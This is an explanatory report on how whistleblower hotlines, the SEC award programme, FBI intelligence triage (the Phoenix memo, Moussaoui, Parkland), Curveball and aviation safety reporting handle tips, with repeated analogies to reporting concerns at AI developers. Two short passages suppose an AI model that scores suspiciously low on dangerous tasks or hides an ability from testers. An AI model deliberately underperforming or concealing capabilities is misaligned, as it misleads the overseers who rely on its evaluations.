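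The replies themselves are less reassuring. Most companies asked for more details about the parking lot, but 46 gave a verdict straight away, split almost evenly for and against. One saw the loan as a way to be "a good steward to the community", while another said its lobbying and anti-bribery policies specifically prohibited it. On the invoices, some companies warned of possible financial fraud, others saw ordinary cash flow management, and two sent the matter to human resources. A reply signed by a named person had an 18% chance of describing the invoice problem as serious, compared with 4% for other replies.

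The companies' characteristics explained little of this variation. Soltes suspects the variation came from the people who handled the reports or the procedures they followed. The chance that a true report gets past triage may therefore depend on who reads it.

Soltes observed only the companies' first replies. He did not answer their questions, to avoid wasting their time and creating legal risks, so he never learned whether a full investigation would have reached the right result. A company can reply promptly and then investigate poorly or not at all. Soltes quotes a manager at ADT, a security company whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. Before 2014, ADT did not investigate them adequately. At least seven calls over two years had pointed to the same theft scheme, which cost ADT more than $100,000. The manager thought a proper investigation of the first call might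 have limited the loss to $7,000.

### What makes a report easier to substantiate

Substantiation rates depend more on a report's subject than on whether the reporter was anonymous. According to NAVEX, investigators substantiated 74% of reports about the misuse of company assets and the same share of those about data privacy, but only 32% of discrimination reports and 16% of retaliation reports. A missing laptop or a leaked file usually leaves a record. To substantiate retaliation, an investigator has to establish why a manager acted, and the manager can usually offer another reason. A low substantiation rate is therefore weak evidence that the reports were false.

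Reports that identify documents and dates should be easier to check for the same reason, but NAVEX does not publish separate rates for them. Real reports are often imprecise. Compliance officers thought Soltes's first scripts were too exact and well organised to seem real, so he made them more casual. Most companies then had to ask for basic facts, such as the councillor's name and the location of the school. If an AI researcher gives the model version, the test and the date of the run, an investigator will not lose time asking for them. Reporting promptly also helps, because memories fade. The median gap between an incident and the report was 8 days overall and 15 days for accounting matters.

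Investigators substantiated 43% of employees' reports and 33% of those from customers, suppliers and other outsiders, which suggests that inside access helps. But Welch, using the same hotline data in an article for NAVEX, writes that second-hand reports are more valuable and more credible than people had thought. A second-hand reporter may be a supervisor passing on what a worker saw, and a triage desk that rejected all hearsay would lose such reports. At a developer that closes projects to other teams, a worried colleague may have only second-hand information to report.

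Investigators also need a way to ask questions. Many hotlines give an anonymous reporter a PIN and password to log back in, read the investigator's messages and reply. Reporters returned to 31% of anonymous reports in 2025, up from 26% the year before. NAVEX links this to a slight rise in the substantiation rate for anonymous reports, but that rate has stayed at 33 or 34% since 2022. Follow-up may also help in a way the rate doesn't show. The rate excludes cases closed for lack of information, so an answer that lets investigators complete such a case adds it to the calculation, whether or not they substantiate it. At four companies, however, Soltes reached only an answering machine or message service, which left investigators no way to question anonymous callers.

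## The SEC whistleblower program's records

Hotline records usually end when the company closes the case. The SEC, the US markets regulator, keeps records of tips that people take outside the company, and it pays some of those people through a whistleblower program that Congress created in 2010. By September 2024, the program had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

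### From tip to award

1. A person sends the SEC a written tip about a possible breach of securities law. The sender can be an employee, but also an investor, a competitor or anyone else.
2. The Office of Market Intelligence, part of the SEC's enforcement division, triages the tip. The whistleblower office, which runs the awards, does not sort tips.
3. Investigators open a case or use the tip in one that is already open.
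4. If the case ends in monetary sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website.
5. The tipster has 90 days from the notice to claim an award.
6. Lawyers in the whistleblower office ask the investigators what the tip contributed and recommend a decision. A staff committee issues a preliminary ruling, which the claimant can contest before it becomes final. Someone whose claim fails can appeal to a federal court.
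7. The SEC pays successful claimants between 10% and 30% of the money it has collected.

If the SEC collects $5 million, the tipsters share between $500,000 (10%) and $1.5 million (30%). In smaller cases like this one, the default award under the rules is 30%, unless the tipster gave little help, delayed reporting, took part in the misconduct or interfered with the company's own reporting system.

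How much a whistleblower is paid depends on the money the SEC collects, not the amount a court orders. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and helped staff prepare subpoenas. The SEC granted an award but paid nothing, because it had not yet collected any money in the case.

### Tips and awards since 2024

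The SEC's fiscal year ends in September.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tips | about 24,980 | about 27,000 |
| Tips from the same two people | over 14,000 | about 12,000 |
| Tips from everyone else | under 11,000 | about 15,000 |
| People who received awards | 47 | 48 |
| Total awarded | over $255 million | over $60 million |
| Enforcement actions with an award | 28 | 31 |
| Awards cut for late reporting | 3 | 8 |
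| Awards cut for the tipster's part in the misconduct | 3 | 4 |

The number of tips is a poor measure of how many people are reporting, because two senders account for so many of them. They sent nearly 7,000 of the 18,354 tips in 2023 and more than half of all tips in 2024. The total rose by more than a third between those years, although everyone else sent slightly fewer tips. In 2025 the total rose by only 8%, but tips from everyone else rose by more than a third.

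Tips from the same two people also distort the SEC's breakdown by subject, which counts tips rather than tipsters. A hotline or regulator can correct for this only if it can tell that many reports came from one person. An anonymous channel could link those reports by giving each reporter a lasting code, like the PINs that let reporters return to a hotline.

A few very large awards dominate the yearly totals. In 2024 two people shared about $98 million for a single case, well over a third of the year's total. The number of recipients hardly changed the next year, but the average award fell from about $5.4 million to $1.3 million.

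*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that awards recovered in fiscal 2026, when the SEC made 65 of them worth more than $158 million. In the first three months of that year, the SEC decided 24 claims and denied them all, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, so that quarter was not representative of the full year.

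### Why awards divided by tips is not a success rate

In 2025 the SEC gave awards to 48 people and received about 27,000 tips, a ratio of about 0.18%. Excluding tips from the two prolific senders, the ratio is 0.32%. Neither figure measures the share of tips that were true or useful.

The awards and the tips in any one year mostly belong to different cases. The SEC makes an award only after an investigation, a court case and a claim have all finished, and payment can take longer still. In 2025 the SEC paid whistleblowers about $170 million, nearly three times what it awarded that year, because it was still paying earlier awards. The lag also explains how awards could more than double in 2026 while enforcement shrank. The SEC obtained orders for about $2.7 billion in 2025, according to Orrick (2026), excluding one old Ponzi scheme case and sums that the SEC treated as satisfied in other proceedings.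 The SEC (2026) reported in November that the 2026 figure, on nearly the same basis, was about $860 million.

Growth in the number of tips makes the ratio misleading even if the lag never changes. Suppose every award comes five years after the tip, and the number of tips doubles over those five years while their quality stays the same. This year's awards divided by this year's tips will be half the true rate.

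Many useful tips never earn an award. A tip may lead to a sanction of $900,000, which is below the threshold. Another may help staff rule out a suspicion, or point them to misconduct they cannot prove. In 2025 the SEC investigated and closed 1,095 matters without enforcement action, according to Orrick, and none of these could produce an award. A tipster may also miss the notice and never claim an award.

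The ratio of awards to tips can be much lower than the share of tips that are useful. In a hypothetical example, 200 of 10,000 tips help an investigation. Of those 200, 100 contribute to a successful enforcement action, including 40 that contribute to one with sanctions above $1 million. Of the 40 tipsters, 30 claim an award and qualify. The ratio of awards to tips is therefore 0.3%, although 2% of the tips were useful.

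Counting only people who claimed an award does not solve the problem. In 2025, the SEC denied awards to 275 people and granted them to about 15% of the people whose claims it decided. But some people claim awards in cases that have no connection to their tips, and the SEC barred five claimants from the program that year for repeatedly making such claims or frivolous ones. Some of the other denials may reflect poor triage. The SEC often denies claims because the tipster's information never reached enforcement staff or because they did not use it, which could mean that the tip was worthless or that someone misjudged it.

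Calculating a real success rate would require following all the tips from one year until each was closed, and recording how many the triage staff passed on and how many helped. The annual reports for 2024 and 2025 give neither number. The 2024 report describes the triage staff, who include lawyers, accountants and market specialists, but doesn't give how often they are right.

### What makes a tip usable

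The award rules are the program's closest thing to an official description of a good tip. They reward information that saves investigators work or that they could not easily have learned otherwise.

| Quality | What the SEC looks for |
|---|---|
| Original | Facts from the tipster's own experience, or analysis that reveals something not generally known |
| Voluntary | Information that arrives before the authorities ask the tipster about the matter |
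| Prompt | No unreasonable delay, so that staff can protect investors, gather evidence and sue before time limits expire |
| Significant | Information that opens a case, widens it or bears closely on the charges |
| Supported by further help | Explanations of complex transactions, and the names of key witnesses and documents |
| Hard to obtain otherwise | Evidence of continuing harm, or of misconduct partly abroad |

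On its program page, the SEC asks for information that is "specific, timely and credible", but a tip does not have to be the first on its subject. Of the 47 people who received awards in 2024, 27 prompted the SEC to open an investigation or examination, and 20 contributed significantly to one already under way. In the case that led to $98 million in awards, the first tipster received about $82 million, and another, who came later and helped with one part of the case, received about $16 million. A triage desk that discarded tips about matters already under investigation could lose much of this help.

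Several awards went to people who kept working with investigators long after their first message. One group met enforcement staff many times, and the leads it provided widened both the investigation and the charges. An engineer at an AI developer may likewise need to explain an odd test result several times, to people with different expertise, before anyone can judge it. A reporting form that accepts one message and then closes the case would prevent that.

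The criteria have a weakness as a guide to triage. The SEC applies them after a tip has led to a successful case, when its significance is much easier to see than on the day it arrived. Nobody can tell from the awards whether rejected tips lacked these qualities or had them and the reader missed them.

About 62% of award recipients in 2024 were insiders, such as current or former employees, and the rest were outsiders. The SEC's shorter report for 2025 did not include this split. The SEC does not divide insiders by seniority, so the share who were rank-and-file staff is unknown, as it is in ACFE's figures.

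Neither report gives the share of recipients who first raised the matter with their employer. The rules do not require internal reporting, but it can increase the award. In 2024, the SEC awarded more than $37 million to a whistleblower who kept pressing an employer until the company investigated and reported itself to the SEC, and who then helped the SEC's investigators. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) found that 50% of whistleblowers who sued under the False Claims Act, the law on fraud against the government, had reported internally before they went to the authorities. Whistleblowers at companies with weaker governance were less likely to do so.

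### The Madoff tips

The SEC's best-known failure involved an outsider whose tips met most of the criteria above. Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones, until it collapsed in December 2008. Harry Markopolos, who had worked for a rival investment firm in Boston, first warned the SEC about Madoff in May 2000. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) quotes his later account, in which he wrote that he reported his concerns five times and "no one would listen until it was far too late".

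The SEC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, investigated the failure and published a long report in August 2009. The report describes Markopolos's 2005 memo, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", which listed about 30 warning signs. Madoff said he bought shares and used options to limit losses. Markopolos argued that no such strategy could produce such steady returns, and that it would have required an unrealistic volume of options. He considered a Ponzi scheme highly likely.

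SEC staff in Boston took the memo seriously and passed it to the New York office. The New York staff doubted it almost from the start, and they held it against Markopolos that he was neither a Madoff employee nor an investor who had lost money. They had little experience with Ponzi schemes and did not understand how strong his analysis was. They spent much of their investigation on the smaller question of whether Madoff should have registered as an investment adviser.

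The staff could have tested the claim without following the mathematics, by asking an independent third party whether Madoff's trades had taken place. Madoff gave them his account number at the clearing house, which holds records of share trades, and later told the inspector general that he had expected this to expose him, but nobody checked the records. The inspector general found that the SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations of Madoff's business over 16 years, after six substantive complaints, and that none of them was competent.

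In 2010 the SEC set up the Office of Market Intelligence, and the following year it combined the tip records that different offices had kept separately into one database. The award program began in the same period, and its rules now count "independent analysis" as original information, which would cover a memo like Markopolos's. In 2024 four awards were based on such analysis, six on a mixture of analysis and first-hand knowledge, and the other 37 on first-hand knowledge. Analysts with no inside access therefore still account for a small share of awards.

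A safety concern at an AI developer may rest on a technical argument, like Markopolos's memo, rather than on direct evidence such as a forged invoice. A researcher might argue that a model's scores on a dangerous task are too low to be genuine, given how well it does on related tasks. Whoever triages the report may be unable to follow the argument, but could still ask an independent team to repeat the test. If the desk forwards only the reports its staff understand, it will lose some of the most technical ones.

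### What employees' information adds to enforcement

Call and colleagues examined whether enforcement cases end differently when an employee has spoken up. They took US enforcement actions for false financial reporting after 2002 and searched for employee allegations about the same companies. Their main source was 934 complaints to a federal labour agency between 2002 and 2010, in which employees said their employers had punished them for reporting financial misconduct.

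Penalties for companies and employees were higher in the cases with a whistleblower, and guilty executives received longer prison sentences. Compliance Week's *Study whistleblowers are even more costly than you thought* reports that an earlier draft of the study, which covered 145 actions with at least one whistleblower, found penalties 30% higher and prison sentences nearly twice as long.

However, the paper also found that whistleblowers lengthened the process by about ten months on average, JD Supra reported, perhaps because they gave investigators more to check. The published version, which used a different sample, found that regulators began proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved. Both findings could be true if good information makes a case easier to open but also larger.

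These results cannot show that the employees caused the heavier penalties. Serious frauds have more witnesses and do more damage, so they may attract both whistleblowers and large fines. The draft controlled for the number and type of violations, which partly addresses this problem. The study also includes only cases that ended in enforcement, so it leaves out any allegation that regulators wrongly ignored. Because the complaints date from before the SEC's award program took effect, the study measures the value of employees' information, not the effect of paying for it.

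### Whether rewards draw weak claims

Critics fear that rewards will encourage baseless accusations and lead employees to go straight to the government with problems their employer could have fixed. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, tested both fears on more than 5,000 whistleblower lawsuits brought under the False Claims Act from 1994 to 2012. Dyck and colleagues had linked that act to more employee whistleblowing in healthcare.

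Three appeals-court decisions, at different times, had made such lawsuits more rewarding in some parts of the country but not in others. Dey and colleagues could therefore compare the change in the affected courts with the change elsewhere:

effect = (after − before, affected courts) − (after − before, other courts)

The subtraction removes the effect of any national trend in the number of lawsuits. It works only if the number in the affected courts would otherwise have followed the same trend as in other courts.

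Larger rewards brought 6.9% more lawsuits, and the additional cases were not obviously weaker. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average claim. The share of cases it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3%. Dey and colleagues interpret the longer investigations as a sign that the information merited more of the department's time. Confusing claims could also take longer to investigate, so the settlements are better evidence of the claims' quality. The share of whistleblowers who had first reported internally did not fall.

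The employers' responses suggest why many of these people went further. By the whistleblowers' account, companies ignored most of their concerns and opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases. More than a third said the company fired them, and only 21% described no retaliation. Companies might describe these events differently, but the researchers also used public records to compare whistleblowers with similar colleagues at the same firms. The whistleblowers' estimated incomes were 7 to 9% lower up to ten years later, a loss of about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. This estimate is rough because the researchers used neighbourhood incomes in place of actual pay. The expected reward was about $140,000, which would cover such a loss for more than 20 years.

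The finding about weak claims may not apply to tips. Suing requires filing a case in court, whereas an SEC tip requires only an online form, and no one could easily file 14,000 lawsuits in a year. A channel that offers rewards and makes reporting easy will probably receive more poor reports than this study suggests.

Rewards can also prevent misconduct, which counts of tips and awards don't measure. Lee found that state laws rewarding whistleblowers reduced a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7%, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The SEC program had an effect of similar size. If a program deters fraud, it may eventually receive fewer good tips because there is less fraud to report.

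Very large rewards could backfire by discouraging managers from telling staff about defects. The McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model by Zheng and Nan in which a manager who finds a defect must decide whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it outside for a reward. If the reward is too large, the manager may keep quiet and the defect may remain. The model isn't based on data, but the same thing could plausibly happen at AI developers, which already have reasons to restrict what staff can see.

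### The role of private lawyers

Many tipsters hire a lawyer, who typically works for a share of any award. The law professor Alexander Platt criticised this arrangement in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023). He argued that the SEC has come to rely on private lawyers to find and prepare tips, although they do much of this work in secret and answer to no one for how they do it. The SEC usually removes the case name and award percentage from its published decisions to protect tipsters, but outsiders then cannot easily tell whether a law firm earned its fee, or whether the SEC gives more attention to firms it knows.

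There is a reasonable case for involving lawyers. A firm that is paid only when its client wins has reason to turn away weak tips and to put strong ones into a form that investigators can use. Anyone can send the SEC an anonymous tip, but an anonymous tipster must report through a lawyer to be eligible for an award. It can also make sense for triage staff to read a tip sooner if the same firm's earlier tips proved sound, though true reports from people without a lawyer may then wait longer.

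A lawyer's incentives also depend on the likely penalty rather than the danger. If a tip has a 10% chance of leading to a $20 million sanction, the award would be 20% of that, and the lawyer would take a third of the award, then the expected fee is 0.1 × $20 million × 0.2 × 1/3, or about $133,000, which may justify months of work. If a researcher at an AI developer reports a dangerous model whose release would break no law, the expected sanction and fee are both zero.

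## Inquiries into tips that intelligence and police agencies mishandled

Statistics on tips seldom show what happened to a report that produced no result. Investigators in an official inquiry can find out by searching emails and computer logs and questioning everyone who handled the report, as the SEC's inspector general did after the Madoff fraud. Two of the best-documented cases involve FBI field agents who raised concerns in the weeks before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both agents wrote to their own headquarters, so they were more like an engineer using an internal channel than an outsider tipping off the SEC.

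### The Phoenix memo

Kenneth Williams, an agent in the FBI's Phoenix office, noticed that an unusual number of the people his office was investigating were studying aviation. In a memo dated 10 July 2001, he suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation schools so that they could later attack civil aircraft. He asked headquarters to list the schools, contact them, discuss the theory with other intelligence agencies and seek access to visa records.

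The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005) traces how the FBI handled the memo. The Phoenix office took 17 days to upload it to the FBI's case system, and only three of the eight named recipients read it before the attacks.

| Named recipient | What they did before 11 September |
|---|---|
| Chief of the Radical Fundamentalist Unit | Never saw it |
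| Analyst in that unit | Read it, handed it to the bin Laden unit and closed the file |
| Acting chief of the bin Laden unit | Heard a brief summary but saw no copy |
| Analyst in the bin Laden unit | Read it and planned research, but never began |
| Two other headquarters analysts | Never saw it |
| New York agent on the bin Laden squad | Read it, disagreed and did not reply |
| New York agent on another squad | Never saw it |

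The FBI's computer system alerted only the person a clerk had assigned the memo to. Anyone else named on it had to search the system for their own name, which few people did regularly.

The first analyst closed the file on 7 August, eight days after she received it, with the note "no action at this time, will reconvene on this issue". Her unit chief had told staff to close files promptly, and she knew the research would take a while. The FBI had dealt with the memo quickly as measured by days to closure, a statistic that hotline operators also use.

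The bin Laden unit's analyst meant to return to the memo. She emailed it to a colleague in another field office, asking to hear back if anything stood out, and got no answer. She then turned to more urgent work, including several threats of imminent attack and dozens of leads a day from the bombing of the USS Cole. The FBI had a separate division for long-range analysis, but the division's only analyst on bin Laden had moved to another unit in July, and nobody had replaced her.

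Williams's choices made the memo easier to set aside. He marked it "routine" because he knew of no specific plot, and he expected to wait at least a couple of months for a response. He wanted the New York agents' expert opinion, but he labelled their copy "read and clear", which meant they did not have to act. He never called to ask about progress. The New York agent who read the memo thought its evidence of a bin Laden network in Arizona was weak. That objection may have been fair, but Williams never heard it, so he could not answer it or look for better evidence.

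None of the people who handled the memo broke a rule. Analysts set their own priorities, and their supervisors saw only what the analysts chose to show them. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General criticised some individual decisions but mostly blamed this system and the years-long neglect of analysis that did not serve a current case.

### The Minneapolis office and Zacarias Moussaoui

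The second case began on 15 August, when a flight school manager told the FBI's Minneapolis office about a student, Zacarias Moussaoui. Moussaoui had no pilot's licence, had paid more than $8,000 in cash and wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Agents arrested him the next day for overstaying his permitted visit. He refused to let them search his laptop, and they expected the immigration service to deport him within seven to ten days.

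The case agent was soon convinced that Moussaoui planned to use an aircraft for an attack. His office in Minneapolis could seek an ordinary criminal search warrant or a warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). A FISA warrant required probable cause that Moussaoui was acting for a foreign power, a term that included terrorist groups. Headquarters advised that a failed application for a criminal warrant would make the FISA court suspicious of a later request, so the office tried FISA first. French officials then linked Moussaoui to a rebel leader in Chechnya. Headquarters replied that this was not enough, because it believed the foreign power had to be a group that the government had already identified to the court.

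The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006) describes the legal review of the request. A headquarters supervisor consulted four FBI lawyers one after another, briefing each orally and telling them he thought the evidence was too weak. He gave none of them the case agent's 26-page report, and nobody from Minneapolis took part. All four agreed with him. Because they relied on much the same summary, their agreement was little more informative than a single lawyer's opinion.

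One of the lawyers recalled asking whether the FBI knew of anyone sending people to the United States for flight training, and being told no. The supervisor did not remember the question, and the analyst who accompanied him denied that it came up. The analyst had printed the Phoenix memo five days earlier, after finding it in a search for the Chechen leader's name. She had shown it to nobody, and later said she could not recall reading it.

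On 28 August the most senior of the four lawyers rejected the FISA request. The reason for not seeking a criminal warrant had been that it might harm that request. This no longer applied, but nobody at headquarters or in Minneapolis suggested a criminal warrant again. The case agent later said it had not occurred to him.

The two offices already distrusted each other. Headquarters staff thought the Minneapolis office habitually claimed "the sky is falling", and Minneapolis staff thought headquarters kept raising the standard of proof. On 27 August the headquarters supervisor complained that the request was worded to get people "spun up". According to his notes, the Minneapolis supervisor replied that he wanted to stop Moussaoui from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. The headquarters supervisor did not remember hearing this.

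The acting chief of the Minneapolis office telephoned the unit chief but never called the section chief above him, who had been told to expect a complaint. The acting chief said later that he had used the proper channels and that French police would search the laptop once Moussaoui reached France. His subordinate suspected that, as a temporary boss with no background in terrorism, he was reluctant to press the matter. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the FBI's acting director heard of the case before 11 September. The head of the CIA heard of it on 23 August, in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but he regarded it as the FBI's business.

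Headquarters sent a summary of the case to the CIA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and other agencies on 4 September. It contained most of the facts but left out the Minneapolis agents' conclusion that Moussaoui had been preparing to seize a 747. The unit chief explained that the FBI did not normally speculate in such messages. The case agent briefed the local FAA office in person the next day, apparently without effect. A summary at an AI developer would similarly lose its most important content if it listed a model's test scores but omitted the testers' fear that the model was hiding an ability.

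Marking a report as urgent was not enough to get it through. Williams's memo was marked "routine", while the Minneapolis warrant request, which Samit (2001) drafted as the case agent, had the FBI's highest priority, "immediate". The two cases passed through the same headquarters unit within a month of each other, and each would have made the other more credible, but nobody had the job of comparing them. The warning system was also not set up to pick out either report. According to *Foresight — and Hindsight*, part of the Commission's findings, the CIA's counterterrorism centre had never drawn up a list of warning signs for attacks with hijacked aircraft, such as suspects learning to fly large jets.

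### The call about the Parkland gunman

The FBI could have avoided a failure in 2018 without such analysis. On 5 January, a woman who knew Nikolas Cruz called the bureau's national tip line. She said that he owned guns, wanted to kill people and had posted disturbing messages, and she feared he would attack a school. The call-taker searched the FBI's records and found a September 2017 tip about a YouTube comment, posted under Cruz's name, about planning to become "a professional school shooter". Agents had closed that case because they could not establish who wrote the comment.

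The new call could have solved that problem, because the caller knew who Cruz was and where he lived. But the call-taker, after speaking to a supervisor, closed the matter without telling the FBI's Miami office. On 14 February Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The FBI admitted two days later that its rules had required staff to treat the call as a potential threat to life and forward it to Miami.

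The tip line received more than 765,000 calls in 2017, or about 2,100 a day. After the shooting, the FBI added supervisors there and tightened its review of calls about threats to life. In 2022 the Justice Department agreed to pay $127.5 million to settle lawsuits by survivors and victims' families.

The failures to act on the Phoenix memo and the Parkland tip need different remedies. Nobody had told FBI analysts what to do with a theory about flight students, whereas the tip line's staff had a suitable rule and did not follow it. A second reader could have caught the Parkland error by comparing the call with the rule, but assessing the Phoenix memo would also have taken time and expertise.

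### Curveball, a false source who was believed

Agencies can also believe too much of what they hear, as they did with a source codenamed Curveball. He was an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany and claimed that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. German intelligence passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed nearly 100 reports based on it in 2000 and 2001.

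The presidential commission on Iraq intelligence, which reported in 2005, found that American analysts had relied almost entirely on an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball for their claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The only American official who had met him before the war doubted his reliability. In autumn 2002 a German official warned a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be making things up. The claim still appeared in the official estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002 and in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. Investigators found no such laboratories after the invasion. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in 2004, and he later admitted that he had lied.

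Curveball's reports looked usable because they were detailed and technically plausible, and they seemed to come from an insider. They also matched what analysts already believed about Iraq, whereas Williams's theory did not match what FBI staff believed about flight students, many of whom came from the Middle East for ordinary reasons. In both cases, staff relied on their existing beliefs when they should have checked the tip.

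Internal warnings about Curveball also failed. CIA officers who had heard doubts about him argued with the analysts who trusted him, but the agency's leaders later denied that anyone had warned them before Powell's speech. An organisation therefore needs a way to pass on doubts about reports it has already accepted, as well as a way to receive new reports.

### Grading the source and the claim separately

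Intelligence agencies have long rated how far they trust a source separately from how far they believe what the source says. NATO and many police forces use versions of this method, often called the Admiralty code. The recipient gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
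| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

An experienced agent's untested theory might earn B3 or B6. Curveball's early reports would have been F at best for reliability, even if the content looked like a 2, because the Americans who used them could not question him. F and 6 are useful because they separate "we don't know" from "we don't believe it". A first-time or anonymous reporter at an AI developer would often start at F, a reason to check the claim by other means.

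The code works less well in practice. In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (2023), Mandel and colleagues asked professional intelligence analysts, 25 in one experiment and 27 in another, to estimate how likely information was to be accurate from its two grades. As the two grades diverged, for example when a reliable source supplied an improbable claim, analysts agreed less with one another and became less consistent with their own earlier answers. Separate grades should help most with these mismatched reports, because a single grade would be enough when a reliable source says something plausible.

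The experiments tested only how analysts interpret grades that others had assigned. Analysts may also disagree about which grades to assign, which would add to the inconsistency. Giving each grade a fixed numerical meaning might reduce the disagreement, but analysts would still lack evidence about a source whom nobody has met.

### When penalties produce too many reports

Punishing people who fail to report, as agencies may be tempted to do after a missed warning, can make reports less useful. The economist Előd Takáts showed how in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), a model of the rules that require banks to report suspected money laundering. The bank knows more than the government about which transactions look suspicious, and the government can fine the bank if a transaction it did not report turns out to be criminal. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by reporting weaker suspicions.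 In the extreme case it reports everything, and investigators can no longer use the reports to decide where to look.

A simplified version shows the effect. Let *p* be the bank's estimate of the chance that a transaction is criminal, *F* the fine for failing to report a criminal one and *c* the cost of filing a report. The bank files a report when

*p* × *F* > *c*

Suppose filing a report costs $100 and the bank has 1,000 transactions. It puts the chance of crime at 50% for 10 of them, 10% for another 90 and 1% for the remaining 900. If these estimates are right, about 23 of the transactions are criminal (5 + 9 + 9). Investigators can check 50 reports. The reports don't show how suspicious the bank was, so if investigators receive more than 50, they choose which ones to check at random.

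| Fine | Bank reports if *p* is above | Reports filed | Criminal transactions among them | Criminal transactions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 20% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| $2,000 | 5% | 100 | 14 | 7 |
| $20,000 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 23 | about 1 |

A moderate fine helps because it leads the bank to file useful reports that it would otherwise withhold. Under the largest fine, the bank reports every criminal transaction, but investigators identify almost none of them.

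Takáts's remedies include lower fines and a fee for each report, which would discourage the weakest ones. Another option is to preserve what the bank knows by including its honest estimate of *p* in each report. Investigators could then check the 10 strongest reports and 40 of the next group, and would find about 9 criminal transactions under either of the two larger fines. However, a bank that feared blame might exaggerate its estimates, as an office might mark everything "immediate".

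The model fits compulsory reporting better than whistleblowing. A bank risks a fine for staying silent, whereas an employee more often risks retaliation for speaking, so a fee for reporting would make the employee's problem worse. But a developer that disciplined engineers for every anomaly they failed to report could create the same excess of reports. The FBI had a similar problem in 2001 without any fines. An office could send "read and clear" messages to others with little burden on itself, and the New York office received an enormous number of them every day.

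### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Inquiries follow disasters, so they examine the reports that turned out to matter. Roberta Wohlstetter described the resulting distortion in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her study of why the Japanese attack of 1941 surprised the United States. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote. American officials had plenty of signals (evidence that pointed to the attack), but these arrived among a mass of noise (evidence that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere).

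The FBI's files support her argument. The chief of the Radical Fundamentalist Unit said that he reviewed 30 to 45 memos a day. At that rate he would have read roughly 900 to 1,350 other memos between the day the Phoenix memo reached headquarters and the attacks. After the attacks, the FBI searched its records for terms such as "flight schools" and "hijackings" to gather material that congressional investigators had expressed interest in but not specifically requested. It found two documents from 1998, a memo about Middle Eastern men taking flying lessons in Oklahoma and a report of a plan to fly an aircraft loaded with explosives into the World Trade Center. The FBI knew which terms to use because the attacks had already happened. Those terms produced what looks like a pattern, but a search for truck bombs or poison gas might have produced one too.

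The Phoenix memo was also less prophetic than it now seems. Williams was thinking mainly of people who might bomb or sabotage an aircraft, and most of the students he described were not training as pilots. The 9/11 Commission concluded that acting on his memo promptly would not have uncovered the plot, though it might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously. Moussaoui's belongings, which agents finally searched on 11 September, contained no warning of an imminent attack. Three of the four lawyers said after the attacks that the Phoenix memo would have changed how they responded to the Minneapolis request, but by then it would have been hard for anyone to think otherwise.

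Hindsight therefore weakens any claim that better handling would have prevented the attacks, but it does much less to excuse the handling. Closing a file before starting the work was a mistake whether or not the theory was right, and so was asking for a legal opinion without supplying the documents. Anyone could have identified these faults in August 2001 without knowing that attacks were coming.

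These inquiries examine only disasters, so they cannot show how often such faults occur. They leave out reports that staff rightly dismissed and those wrongly dismissed without harm. The inspector general's findings extend somewhat beyond a single failure, because witnesses described closing files early, working without supervision and briefing lawyers orally as normal practice. But these practices might have handled most reports well enough. Estimating the chance that a true report gets past triage would require a random sample of closed reports, including those that no disaster followed, and reviewers who did not know how each case had turned out.

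## Reporting systems for hazards that break no rule

By the time a disaster prompts an official inquiry, somebody may already have survived the same mistake. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn anyone else's. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976, to this accident.

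### How NASA handles a report

The FAA, which regulates US aviation, pays for ASRS but does not receive the reports. They go to NASA, the space agency, which cannot punish a pilot. The FAA had recognised that people would not trust a program run by the body that enforces the rules, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from an association of aircraft owners and pilots. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out most of the procedure:

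1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an incident or hazard on a form. A strip on the form carries the sender's name and contact details.
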